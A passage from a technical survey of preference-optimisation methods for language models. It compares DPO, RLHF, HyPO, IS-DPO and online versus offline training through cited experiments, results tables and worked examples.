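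2. Sample two responses, y and y′, to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Compute each sample's log-ratio, a = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and likewise a′, and treat both as fixed numbers.
4. Add λ times the average of ½(a − a′) · [ ∇log π_θ(y|x) − ∇log π_θ(y′|x) ] to DPO's gradient, and update θ.

Treating the log-ratios as fixed avoids the gradient that averages to zero. Subtracting a′ from a reduces noise without changing the average. In the three-response example, each ordinary response has a log-ratio of −0.1 and the rare one has 18.4. If step 2 samples one of each, step 4 pushes the rare response down and the ordinary one up with a strength of 9.3λ. If both samples are ordinary, step 4 does nothing.

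RLHF uses responses sampled from the policy both to compute the reverse-KL penalty on its current behaviour and to judge how good that behaviour is. HyPO uses them only for the penalty, so it needs no labels or scores for them.

In the main test, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure averages three runs:

| Model | Win rate | Reward-model score | Reverse KL |
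|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. The lead in win rate is only about twice its standard error across runs for the smaller model, but clearer for the larger one. HyPO also drifted less from the reference model than DPO in a longer run of five epochs.

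It is less clear that the policy samples caused the improvement. DPO and HyPO used the same β, so HyPO had more regularisation in total. A larger β or stopping training earlier might have given DPO some of the same benefit, and the baselines did not include forward KL on stored samples. The closest comparison is the SPO ablation, in which a reverse-KL penalty on policy samples beat one on labelled responses by only about a percentage point.

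HyPO's win rate was still below the one an earlier paper reported for PPO in a similar set-up. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not fully explain RLHF's gains, and suggest that the reward model may generalise better. The gap between HyPO and PPO is only a rough measure of what scoring fresh responses adds, because the PPO runs came from the earlier paper.

A second test started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained only its last four layers on UltraFeedback:

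| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 28.4% | 30.9% | 7.75 |
| HyPO | 30.7% | 32.2% | 8.09 |

Song and colleagues also penalised the length of each sampled response in this run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. The length penalty could account for part of HyPO's lead, particularly on the length-controlled score. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, DPO and HyPO performed essentially the same, averaging 65.3% and 65.5%.

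HyPO is presented as preserving DPO's computational efficiency. This is largely true of memory, since HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value model, but it takes longer to run because it generates text during training. Summarisation took four to five hours on four GPUs, compared with one to two for DPO, even though summaries had at most 53 tokens. On chat data, one epoch took 18 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 3 for DPO.

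### Estimating the penalty from stored pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to get the on-policy penalty without generating new responses. They start from ½h², the squared penalty that *Generalized Preference Optimization* found inside DPO-type losses, where h is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If both responses are fresh samples from π_θ, the penalty's average gradient is twice the gradient of reverse KL. HyPO's fourth step is half the gradient of this penalty on a fresh pair. On stored pairs, the penalty and reverse-KL gradients agree only while the policy is close to the reference.

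Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradients of the stored-pair penalty and the reverse KL in a setting with four possible responses, using a policy trained towards the RLHF optimum. With β near 1, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. As β fell towards 0.05 and the policy moved away from the reference, this agreement quickly disappeared, and the gradients could point in opposite directions. DPO's built-in regularisation can therefore push a policy further from the reference when it has already drifted.

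Their correction, IS-DAA (importance sampling for direct alignment algorithms), multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] · [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ].

Importance sampling gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce and less to the rest. The existing labels remain valid because people's preference between two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. IS-DPO applies this method to DPO. If the pairs come from π_ref, and π_ref and the current policy can produce the same responses, the IS-DPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on new pairs sampled from the current policy.

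The variance is higher than with ordinary importance weights because w multiplies two whole-response ratios. Two responses like the earlier 200-token one, each with a ratio of about 17,000, give a weight of about 300 million. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap w, according to their text, although their printed formula takes a maximum, which would set a floor. A low cap makes training stable but underweights the pairs that the current policy favours most. In their ablation, a cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of roughly 92% on summarisation.

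Even without a cap, importance weights can't correct for a response that is missing from the data. For the policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), almost every stored pair contains only the first two responses. Their log-ratios are equal, so h is 0 and the estimated penalty is zero, although the true reverse KL is 1.75. With enough samples, the one-in-a-billion response would appear and its huge weight would correct the average, but no real dataset would contain it.

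The weights slow training as the policy shifts probability to the unseen response. Each stored pair has a weight of 0.81 when that response has 10% of the probability, and 0.01 when it has 90%, at which point training nearly stops. Nguyen and colleagues observed average ratios falling during training and compared the effect to early stopping. This prevents further damage from the stored pairs, but doesn't move the policy back toward the reference policy, as HyPO's penalty would.

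Tests of IS-DPO on Llama 3.2 3B used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges for summarisation. With a weak β of 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse as their KL grew. IS-DPO stayed at a KL of about 30 and did not decline, and χPO also largely avoided the decline. With β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the others and still did better, so its advantage didn't come only from staying closer to the reference.

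Results on dialogue and general instructions were less decisive:

| Method | Win rate, Anthropic dialogue | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The dialogue test used 256 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of nearly 3 points. The AlpacaEval differences are about the size of their sampling error. The strongest evidence for the method is its stability on summarisation. The baselines included neither HyPO nor DPO on fresh samples, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit of real sampling is recovered by the weights.

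### What coverage leaves unexplained

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) questions whether coverage and regularisation can account for the advantage of online training. In its experiments, online DPO did better than offline DPO even though both used the same regulariser. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues' analysis shows that the regulariser acts as a reverse-KL penalty on fresh pairs but can act quite differently on stored ones. The paper's stronger objection is that online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the reference isn't particularly useful.

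Coverage can also change during training if new responses are labelled. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a form of DPO that collects a new batch of labelled responses from the current policy in each round. With large enough batches, each update brings the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better, which reduces the next round's error. HyPO and IS-DPO can't benefit from this because neither collects new labels.

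## When the reward is easier to learn than the policy

RLHF's reward model learns from the same labelled pairs as DPO. It then scores every new response the policy samples, so people contribute no new information. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that no calculation on the labels can yield more information about people's preferences than the labels contain. RLHF's second stage can therefore lose information but cannot add any, yet in most comparisons it has produced better policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tries to explain why.

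### When both routes lead to the same policy

Suppose the rewards that the reward model can express are exactly the log-probabilities log π(y|x) of the policies that the language model can represent. Fitting the reward model then means minimising the same loss over the same functions as fitting the policy directly, so the best-fitting reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the best-fitting policy. If β = 1 and an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, as in Xiao and colleagues' objective, the optimal policy for that reward is π̂ itself. Training through a reward model therefore gives the same policy as direct fitting, however many labels there are and whichever responses they cover. With a reference policy in the objective, the theorem also assumes, as DPO's derivation does, that the policy class contains the best-fitting policies.

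The researchers then ran a comparison as close to these conditions as they could. They fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained the reward model and the DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. They compared ordinary DPO with a two-stage route that also used DPO as the optimiser. In the two-stage route, the fine-tuned model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The two-stage route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of ordinary DPO.

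The model wrote all 25 summaries before training started, although the paper calls the two-stage route "online". In the main comparison, that model was also the reference policy, so every response was a stored reference sample and the training was offline in the same sense as EXPO's. Unlike EXPO, the two-stage route used a reward model to score those samples.

In a further experiment, the finished DPO policy generated the summaries and trained on the reward model's ranking of them. It improved again without new human labels, and did better than a policy trained on the original pairs for a second epoch.

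### Explanations that fell short

One possible explanation is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, just as filling in a few more squares makes a Sudoku easier. The researchers tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the model wrote summaries and the reward model ranked them, but the win rate barely changed.

Another explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the original pairs, which came from many different policies, with pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Training the DPO policy on new samples of its own still improved it, which counts against this explanation. But training on samples from the fine-tuned model now only roughly matched ordinary DPO.

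That second result suggests that much of the original 10 to 12 points came from training on responses that resembled the model's own. Once the labelled pairs also resembled the model's responses, the reward model's ranking added little. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages the two-stage route, because GPT-4o was the judge and also supplied the labels that ordinary DPO trained on directly.

An explicit reward model also classified held-out pairs more accurately than the policy's plain log-probability, which in turn did better than DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each score was used to pick the best of many new summaries. This fits the idea that explicit reward models generalise better, but it doesn't explain why they should, given the same starting model and data.

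### Judging and generating

The researchers favour the explanation that a good reward function can be simpler than the policy that is optimal for it. In their example of a maze, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to specify which way to turn in every square.

The same thing happens in text because a language model chooses one token at a time. Suppose an answer has two words and people care only about the second. The reference policy opens with A or B equally often. It follows A with a good second word 90% of the time, and B with one only 10% of the time. A good second word earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. With β = 1, the RLHF optimum opens with A 68% of the time, although the reward doesn't depend on the first word. A reward model only has to recognise good second words, while a policy also has to learn how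 likely each opening is to be followed by one.

DPO has to learn the policy directly from the preference labels. RLHF first learns the reward, which is the simpler function, and then derives the token-level policy from it. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The paper proves that RLHF finds the best-fitting policy in the smaller set, provided the policy class can represent the optimal policy exactly and that policy's implicit reward also counts as simple.

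This would resolve the puzzle without contradicting the data-processing inequality. Both methods start with the same information, but DPO may need more labels because its target is more complicated. Sampling contributes computation rather than new information, since one could in principle calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without drawing any samples.

The argument depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. There is some indirect evidence that the reward for summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

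### Tests in which the advantage should disappear

If this explanation is right, the second stage should stop helping when judging is as hard as generating. Experiments on two such tasks each started from a finished DPO policy and trained it on its own samples, ranked by a reward model.

In the first task, the model wrote two-word summaries of at most five tokens. With so few tokens to choose, the policy has little planning to learn. The extra training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

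The second task instead made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A reward model could predict this score only if it encoded the human summary, and that information would also be enough to write the answer. The extra training brought no improvement on this task, although another epoch of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

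Both results fit the prediction, but each has other possible causes. When summaries are very short, fewer possible responses fall outside the labelled data, so better coverage could also close the gap. In the ROUGE-L task, the original pairs were the best and worst of 25 samples from the fine-tuned model, so ordinary DPO had the well-matched data that it lacked in the main experiment. The reward model may also have been too inaccurate to help, since it had to predict the wording of a reference summary that was not in its input.

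The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with enough labels, but in the main experiment the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the dataset's size. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the policy. That is possible, but it leaves this prediction untested.

### Restricted rewards and restricted policies

A model may fail to learn a complicated target either because it cannot represent the target, however many labels there are, or because it would need more labels than are available. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses these two problems separately.

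In the first problem, labels are unlimited, three responses have true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. The restricted policy has one parameter, x, between −4 and 4, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1. It can make the bad response less likely only by favouring one good response over the other.

DPO leaves this policy at x = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising x improves the fit to comparisons between the first good response and the bad one, but worsens the fit to those between the second and the bad one by just as much. The two good responses are equally popular, which also favours x = 0. RLHF maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which moves x to either end of its range. At x = 4, the policy gives the first good response 87% of the time, the second 2% and the bad one 12%.

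One can restrict the reward model in the same way by forcing the third response's reward to lie halfway between the other two. The best fit is then to give all three the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy. The table shows the RLHF objective J, calculated with the true rewards, for each combination:

| | Unrestricted policy | Restricted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reward model | RLHF 11.6, DPO 11.6 | RLHF 9.9, DPO 8.0 |
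| Restricted reward model | RLHF 8.0, DPO 11.6 | RLHF 8.0, DPO 8.0 |

The paper proves more generally that RLHF is never worse than DPO if only the policy is restricted, as in Li and Xu's bandit with mismatched features. DPO is never worse than RLHF if only the reward model is restricted. The two methods perform equally well if neither the policy nor the reward model is restricted, or if both have the same restriction. If the restrictions differ, either method can perform better.

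Fresh labels don't always help DPO. In the top-right case, an online version of DPO that collects true preferences on newly sampled pairs, using a specially designed sampling scheme, also stays at x = 0. But in a variant of the bottom-right case, with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, fresh labels on the policy's own responses raise J from 15.6 to 20.3 because they add human information that neither RLHF nor offline DPO has.

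It is unclear which case a real language model resembles. The researchers argue that the policy is more likely to be the restricted one, because it must account for how each token affects everything after it. Yet developers often use a smaller network for the reward model than for the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

In a small test with GPT-2 Large, RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO won when they instead trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. Both results match the theory. But in the first, RLHF used the true reward function, so the result shows how RLHF performs with a perfect reward model rather than one learned from preferences.

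### When labels are scarce

The second problem, too few labels, can make the methods perform differently even if both could represent the right answer. The paper's example is a two-token response whose reward depends on only k of d features of the first token. Reward learning can exploit this by searching for a solution that uses few features. DPO can't, because the best policy's first token also depends on what is likely to follow, which involves the remaining features.

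When only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's squared error on the reward differences in n labelled pairs is at most of order k·log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these bounds are about 69/n and 1,000/n, so the reward model would need roughly a fourteenth as many labels to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

That advantage requires a method that finds the best set of k features, which is generally impractical when d is large. The paper's guarantee for a faster method is only of order √(k·log(d)/n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies once n is at least about d², which is a million pairs here. At that point the faster method's guarantee is 0.008, while the lower limit for DPO is 0.001. The theorem therefore shows that a simple reward can give RLHF an advantage, but not that a practical method would obtain it.

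Ordinary reward-model training may favour simple solutions even though it doesn't search for a small set of features. The GPT-2 experiments are consistent with this. On datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

### How implicit rewards generalise

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well DPO would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, but the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward dropped by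 only 3% on average and 7% at most.

Even so, the choice of reward for labelling new training data made a noticeable difference. After DPO, a Gemma 2B model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds of DPO raised this to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) traces the difference to how the two rewards treat individual words. Suppose the training data show that people prefer "Yes" to "No", and only the last layer of each model can change. An explicit reward model scores an answer by multiplying its representation of the whole answer by learned weights. If its representations of "Sure" and "Yes" are similar, training that raises the score for "Yes" also raises the score for "Sure".

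DPO adjusts the output scores of "Yes" and "No" directly. The scores of "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same, so the policy never learns to prefer one to the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at exactly 50%.

Training can lower the reward of one good answer by making another more likely. If the model says "Yes" half the time and "Sure" the other half, making "Yes" more likely must make "Sure" less likely. In a longer response, this can happen wherever two tokens would both fit.

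To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards had learned to prefer particular wordings and ranked the agreeing answer higher only about 2% of the time.

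The results were less extreme on ordinary data. The researchers trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit reward models usually did better on ordinary held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated ones, but implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. Explicit reward models therefore generalise better to new wording, though not necessarily to new subjects.

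In the same paper, Razin and colleagues challenge one version of the claim that judging is easier than generating. In this version, DPO's implicit reward ranks answers badly because the policy must also learn to produce good ones. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified valid cycles with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, even though the policy couldn't produce a single one.

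DPO can learn to distinguish valid answers from invalid ones even when the policy almost never produces a valid one, because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy finds a valid cycle once in a billion attempts. With β = 1, raising that rate to about 2.7 in a billion is enough to give valid cycles a reward 1 higher than invalid ones.

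The explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* is about how many labels each method needs, so the cycle experiment doesn't refute it. The sensitivity to wording could also explain why explicit reward models do better on held-out summaries, which express familiar ideas in new words. This second explanation fits the two-word test less well, because Razin and colleagues' theorem applies even to one-word answers. Both effects may contribute to the difference.

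### What reference samples can't supply

EXPO's preference term, like DPO's, generalises less well than an explicit reward model. It scores a response by log π_θ, which, apart from a scaling factor, is the plain log-probability from the summarisation experiments. In those experiments, log-probability ranked held-out pairs better than DPO's implicit reward but worse than an explicit reward model. Removing the reference policy from the preference term may therefore improve generalisation a little.

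The regulariser doesn't compensate for this, because it only pulls the policy towards the reference. If the reference policy outputs "Sure" and "Nope" equally often, the regulariser favours neither. In the example with one adjustable number, both of EXPO's terms are lowest at x = 0, so EXPO's solution is x = 0 for every λ, and its J is 8.0, the same as DPO's.

A developer could add this missing judgement to the policy's training without changing EXPO's loss. They would use a reward model to rank several stored reference responses to each prompt, then add the best and worst as a pair to the labelled pairs in the preference term. The loss would still be separable and need no sampling during training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* did much the same with DPO's loss in its main experiment, although the gains came partly from using responses that better matched the model's own.

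## Experiments on where the training responses come from

Comparisons of offline and online training often change the loss, the labels and the responses all at once. Better-controlled experiments keep the loss and the labeller fixed and change only which model writes the responses, or when. None of the following studies trained a separable loss such as EXPO's, so their evidence about such losses is indirect.

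### The same responses in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GPO, ran an early set of such experiments in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained policies with the IPO loss, online and offline, on summarisation and dialogue. A preference model fitted to the fixed dataset labelled the online responses, and a separate "golden" preference model judged the results. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies won more often. The researchers then tested five possible explanations:

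| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Offline training still did worse |
| The stored responses are too poor | Replace them with responses from a much better policy | The gap remained |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Measure accuracy on labelled pairs | Offline policies were more accurate but wrote worse responses |
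| Contrastive losses such as IPO are at fault | Train only on the preferred response in each pair | The gap remained |
| The policy is too small | Train larger policies | The gap remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative, because only the order of the data changed. Early in the shuffled run, the policy trains on responses it would not yet generate, and later it trains on some it no longer generates. This suggests that a response is most useful around the time the policy is likely to generate it.

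The third result is possible because a policy can rank a pair correctly while rarely producing either response. Suppose answers A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A policy with probabilities of 0.30, 0.03 and 0.67 correctly gives A a higher implicit reward than B, but its average quality is only 0.33. A policy with probabilities of 0.46, 0.52 and 0.02 ranks A and B the wrong way round, yet its average quality is 0.93. The first policy does worse because it usually answers with C, which accuracy on the stored pair of A and B does not measure.

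Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that on-policy samples help most when the reference policy seldom gives the best responses. In a test where the reward depended only on length, on-policy samples helped when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but made little difference when the best length was already the most common one. The researchers also found that losses that push down the probability of some responses work better than losses that only imitate good ones, and that this benefit adds to that of on-policy samples. EXPO's preference term pushes down the probability of the rejected response, but its regulariser only imitates.

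### How often to refresh the responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly responses become outdated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. At s = 1, the current policy writes every response. In the offline run, s is infinite, and the starting model writes every response. Values in between give *semi-online* training.

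Lanchantin and colleagues also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, so it needs no value model. They ran it only in the fully on-policy setting, with eight responses per prompt in the main mathematics run.

The first task was mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. Each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong were skipped. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three test sets:

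| Training | Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The standard errors are about 1.5 points on Math500 and 0.5 on NuminaMath, so the offline run's lower scores on those two are probably a real difference. AMC23 is too noisy to separate the methods.

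The second task was open-ended chat, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the best and worst became a DPO pair. Two GPT-4 models judged the results, and the table gives both judges' scores, with GPT-4-1106's first and GPT-4o's second:

| Training | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
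| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 updates | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 updates | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 update | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 update | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

Across both tasks, offline DPO achieved between a quarter and just over half of online DPO's improvement over the starting model. Semi-online DPO achieved nearly all of it, except that at an interval of 10, its Arena-Hard score from GPT-4o was 7 points below online DPO's, well outside the margin of error.

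These runs rule out two explanations for the gap. It cannot come from having an explicit reward model, because the same reward model or answer checker labelled the pairs in every run, including the offline ones. It also cannot come from a mismatch between the starting model and the stored data, because the starting model wrote the offline responses.

The mathematics comparison is confounded, however, because the semi-online and online DPO runs also replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, while the offline run kept the original. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference in online DPO too, its answers became extremely short and its reward fell. Updating the reference may account for part of the gap in mathematics. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was larger in chat, where every DPO run kept its original reference.

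Repeating prompts could affect the chat results. With 32 prompts per update and 1,500 updates, training passes over the 1,000 prompts 48 times. An online run generates new answers on each pass, whereas a run that reuses stored answers can overfit to them. Lanchantin and colleagues limited overfitting by choosing the checkpoint from each run that performed best on held-out prompts.

No single refresh interval will suit every run. Chat training was too unstable with an interval of 100, which spans about three passes over the chat data. The best interval probably depends on how far the policy moves between refreshes, which varies with the step size and the data as well as the number of updates. The experiments used only one starting model, and the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

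Even so, a long interval between refreshes of the generating model removes much of the overhead of online training. In mathematics, where each update uses 64 prompts, refreshing every 100 updates lets the model answer 6,400 prompts in parallel.

For EXPO, only the labelled pairs can go stale in this sense, because the reference policy stays fixed. A semi-online version could therefore refresh and relabel the pairs periodically while keeping the same regulariser data. No one appears to have tried this.

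In the closest test, Lanchantin and colleagues added a −log π_θ term on the preferred responses, as in RPO, to semi-online and online DPO in mathematics. The term brought no benefit. Their explanation is that the preferred responses' probabilities did not fall much during training, so the term had little to correct. But this does not test EXPO's regulariser, which uses reference responses instead of preferred ones.

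Fresh samples also did little to protect abilities the training prompts didn't cover. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both chat and maths raised it to 57.3%. Sampling from the policy reveals its mistakes only on the training prompts, which is a reason to include varied prompts in any regulariser.

### When another model writes better answers

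Responses from a stronger model may be better than the policy's own, which are limited by its ability, but the policy may be unlikely to produce anything like them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources in *InCo-DPO*, using the same reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses. They call the starting model's responses "on-policy", although they sampled them only once, before training.

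For a Mistral 7B model with supervised fine-tuning but little further training, pairs written by Qwen2.5 72B Instruct gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than the model's own pairs. The result reversed for two models that had already undergone more extensive instruction tuning:

| Source of both responses | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard |
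|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| The starting model | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| The starting model, continuing a few Qwen tokens | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

The first two rows are almost equal for Llama, so the claim that on-policy data is better is weak for that model. The results also depend on which stronger model supplies the responses. Gemma's AlpacaEval score fell to 57.2 with responses from Athene-70B, even though Athene-70B is much larger than Gemma.

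The last row shows the InCo-DPO method, in which the stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for a specific event, and the policy refuses when it writes the whole response. Given the opening "A few years ago", it describes an event in detail. A few tokens can therefore lead the policy to a better answer that it still mostly generates itself. For Gemma, this raised the average reward of the responses most of the way to that of Qwen's, while the responses remained nearly as likely under the policy as its own.

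The response source was not the only difference between the runs. The continued responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the study tuned training settings only for InCo-DPO. In a separate test at 0.8, InCo-DPO still scored 70.6 on Gemma, 2.2 points above the model's own responses, so the lower temperature does not explain the whole lead. The study tested DPO, SimPO and WPO but no separable loss, and it did not refresh the responses during training in any run.

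Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how the quality of the preferred and rejected responses affects the trained model. They used a reward model to grade five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model on different pairings. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst of the five, raising the preferred response from low quality to the best available increased the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

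The first comparison also widens the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed roughly the same, while a wider gap added about 1 point when the preferred responses were identical. The difference is convincing because the results are averages over three runs, but the quality grades may also reflect stylistic differences between the models that wrote the responses.

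A formula in the paper shows why the preferred responses matter so much. If preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, DPO's optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β).

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this equals π_w, and DPO imitates the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of these responses limits DPO's performance, but under the formula DPO can exceed that quality when β is smaller. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the better answer makes up 60% of the preferred responses and 50% of the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimum gives the better answer 98% of the time.

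According to another theorem in the paper, a good response missing from the preference pairs keeps the same probability after a DPO update. Song and colleagues showed in tests that this does not hold when responses share parameters.

Pan and colleagues also tested what happens when only the rejected responses are fresh. They kept the preferred responses fixed and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy during training. For small β, DPO's weight on each pair is close to ½, so the average gradient is approximately

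−(β/2) · { E_{y∼π_w}[ ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] − E_{y∼π_θ}[ ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] }.

The second average is zero, by the same identity that appears in the RLHF gradient. At this order, fresh rejected responses therefore add only noise, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The next order in β adds a small reverse-KL penalty. The sum has the form of a separable loss, but the experiment used DPO itself.

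The results agree with this analysis. On UltraFeedback, this partly online DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses and 36.5% for ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. On a second dataset, it scored 19.0% and supervised fine-tuning scored 18.7%. Sampling from the policy brings little benefit if the samples can only be used as rejected responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs, by contrast, the policy's best responses became the preferred ones.

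A small share of the model's own responses can still help. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. In the high-quality case, however, the score on TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points.

These findings are compatible with those of Tang, Guo and colleagues. Better answers improve offline training, especially for a weak model. But neither InCo-DPO nor Pan and colleagues' study shows that offline training on better answers can replace a full online run, in which both responses come from the current policy.

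### Matching online training with stored responses

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (*Humanline*, 2025) tried to close the gap between offline and on-policy training by changing the loss rather than the data. For losses such as DPO and GRPO, their method replaces the reference model with the previous version of the policy every k updates. It also clips each token's probability ratio, π_θ/π_ref, to a range of about 0.22 to 4.48 before the ratio enters the loss.

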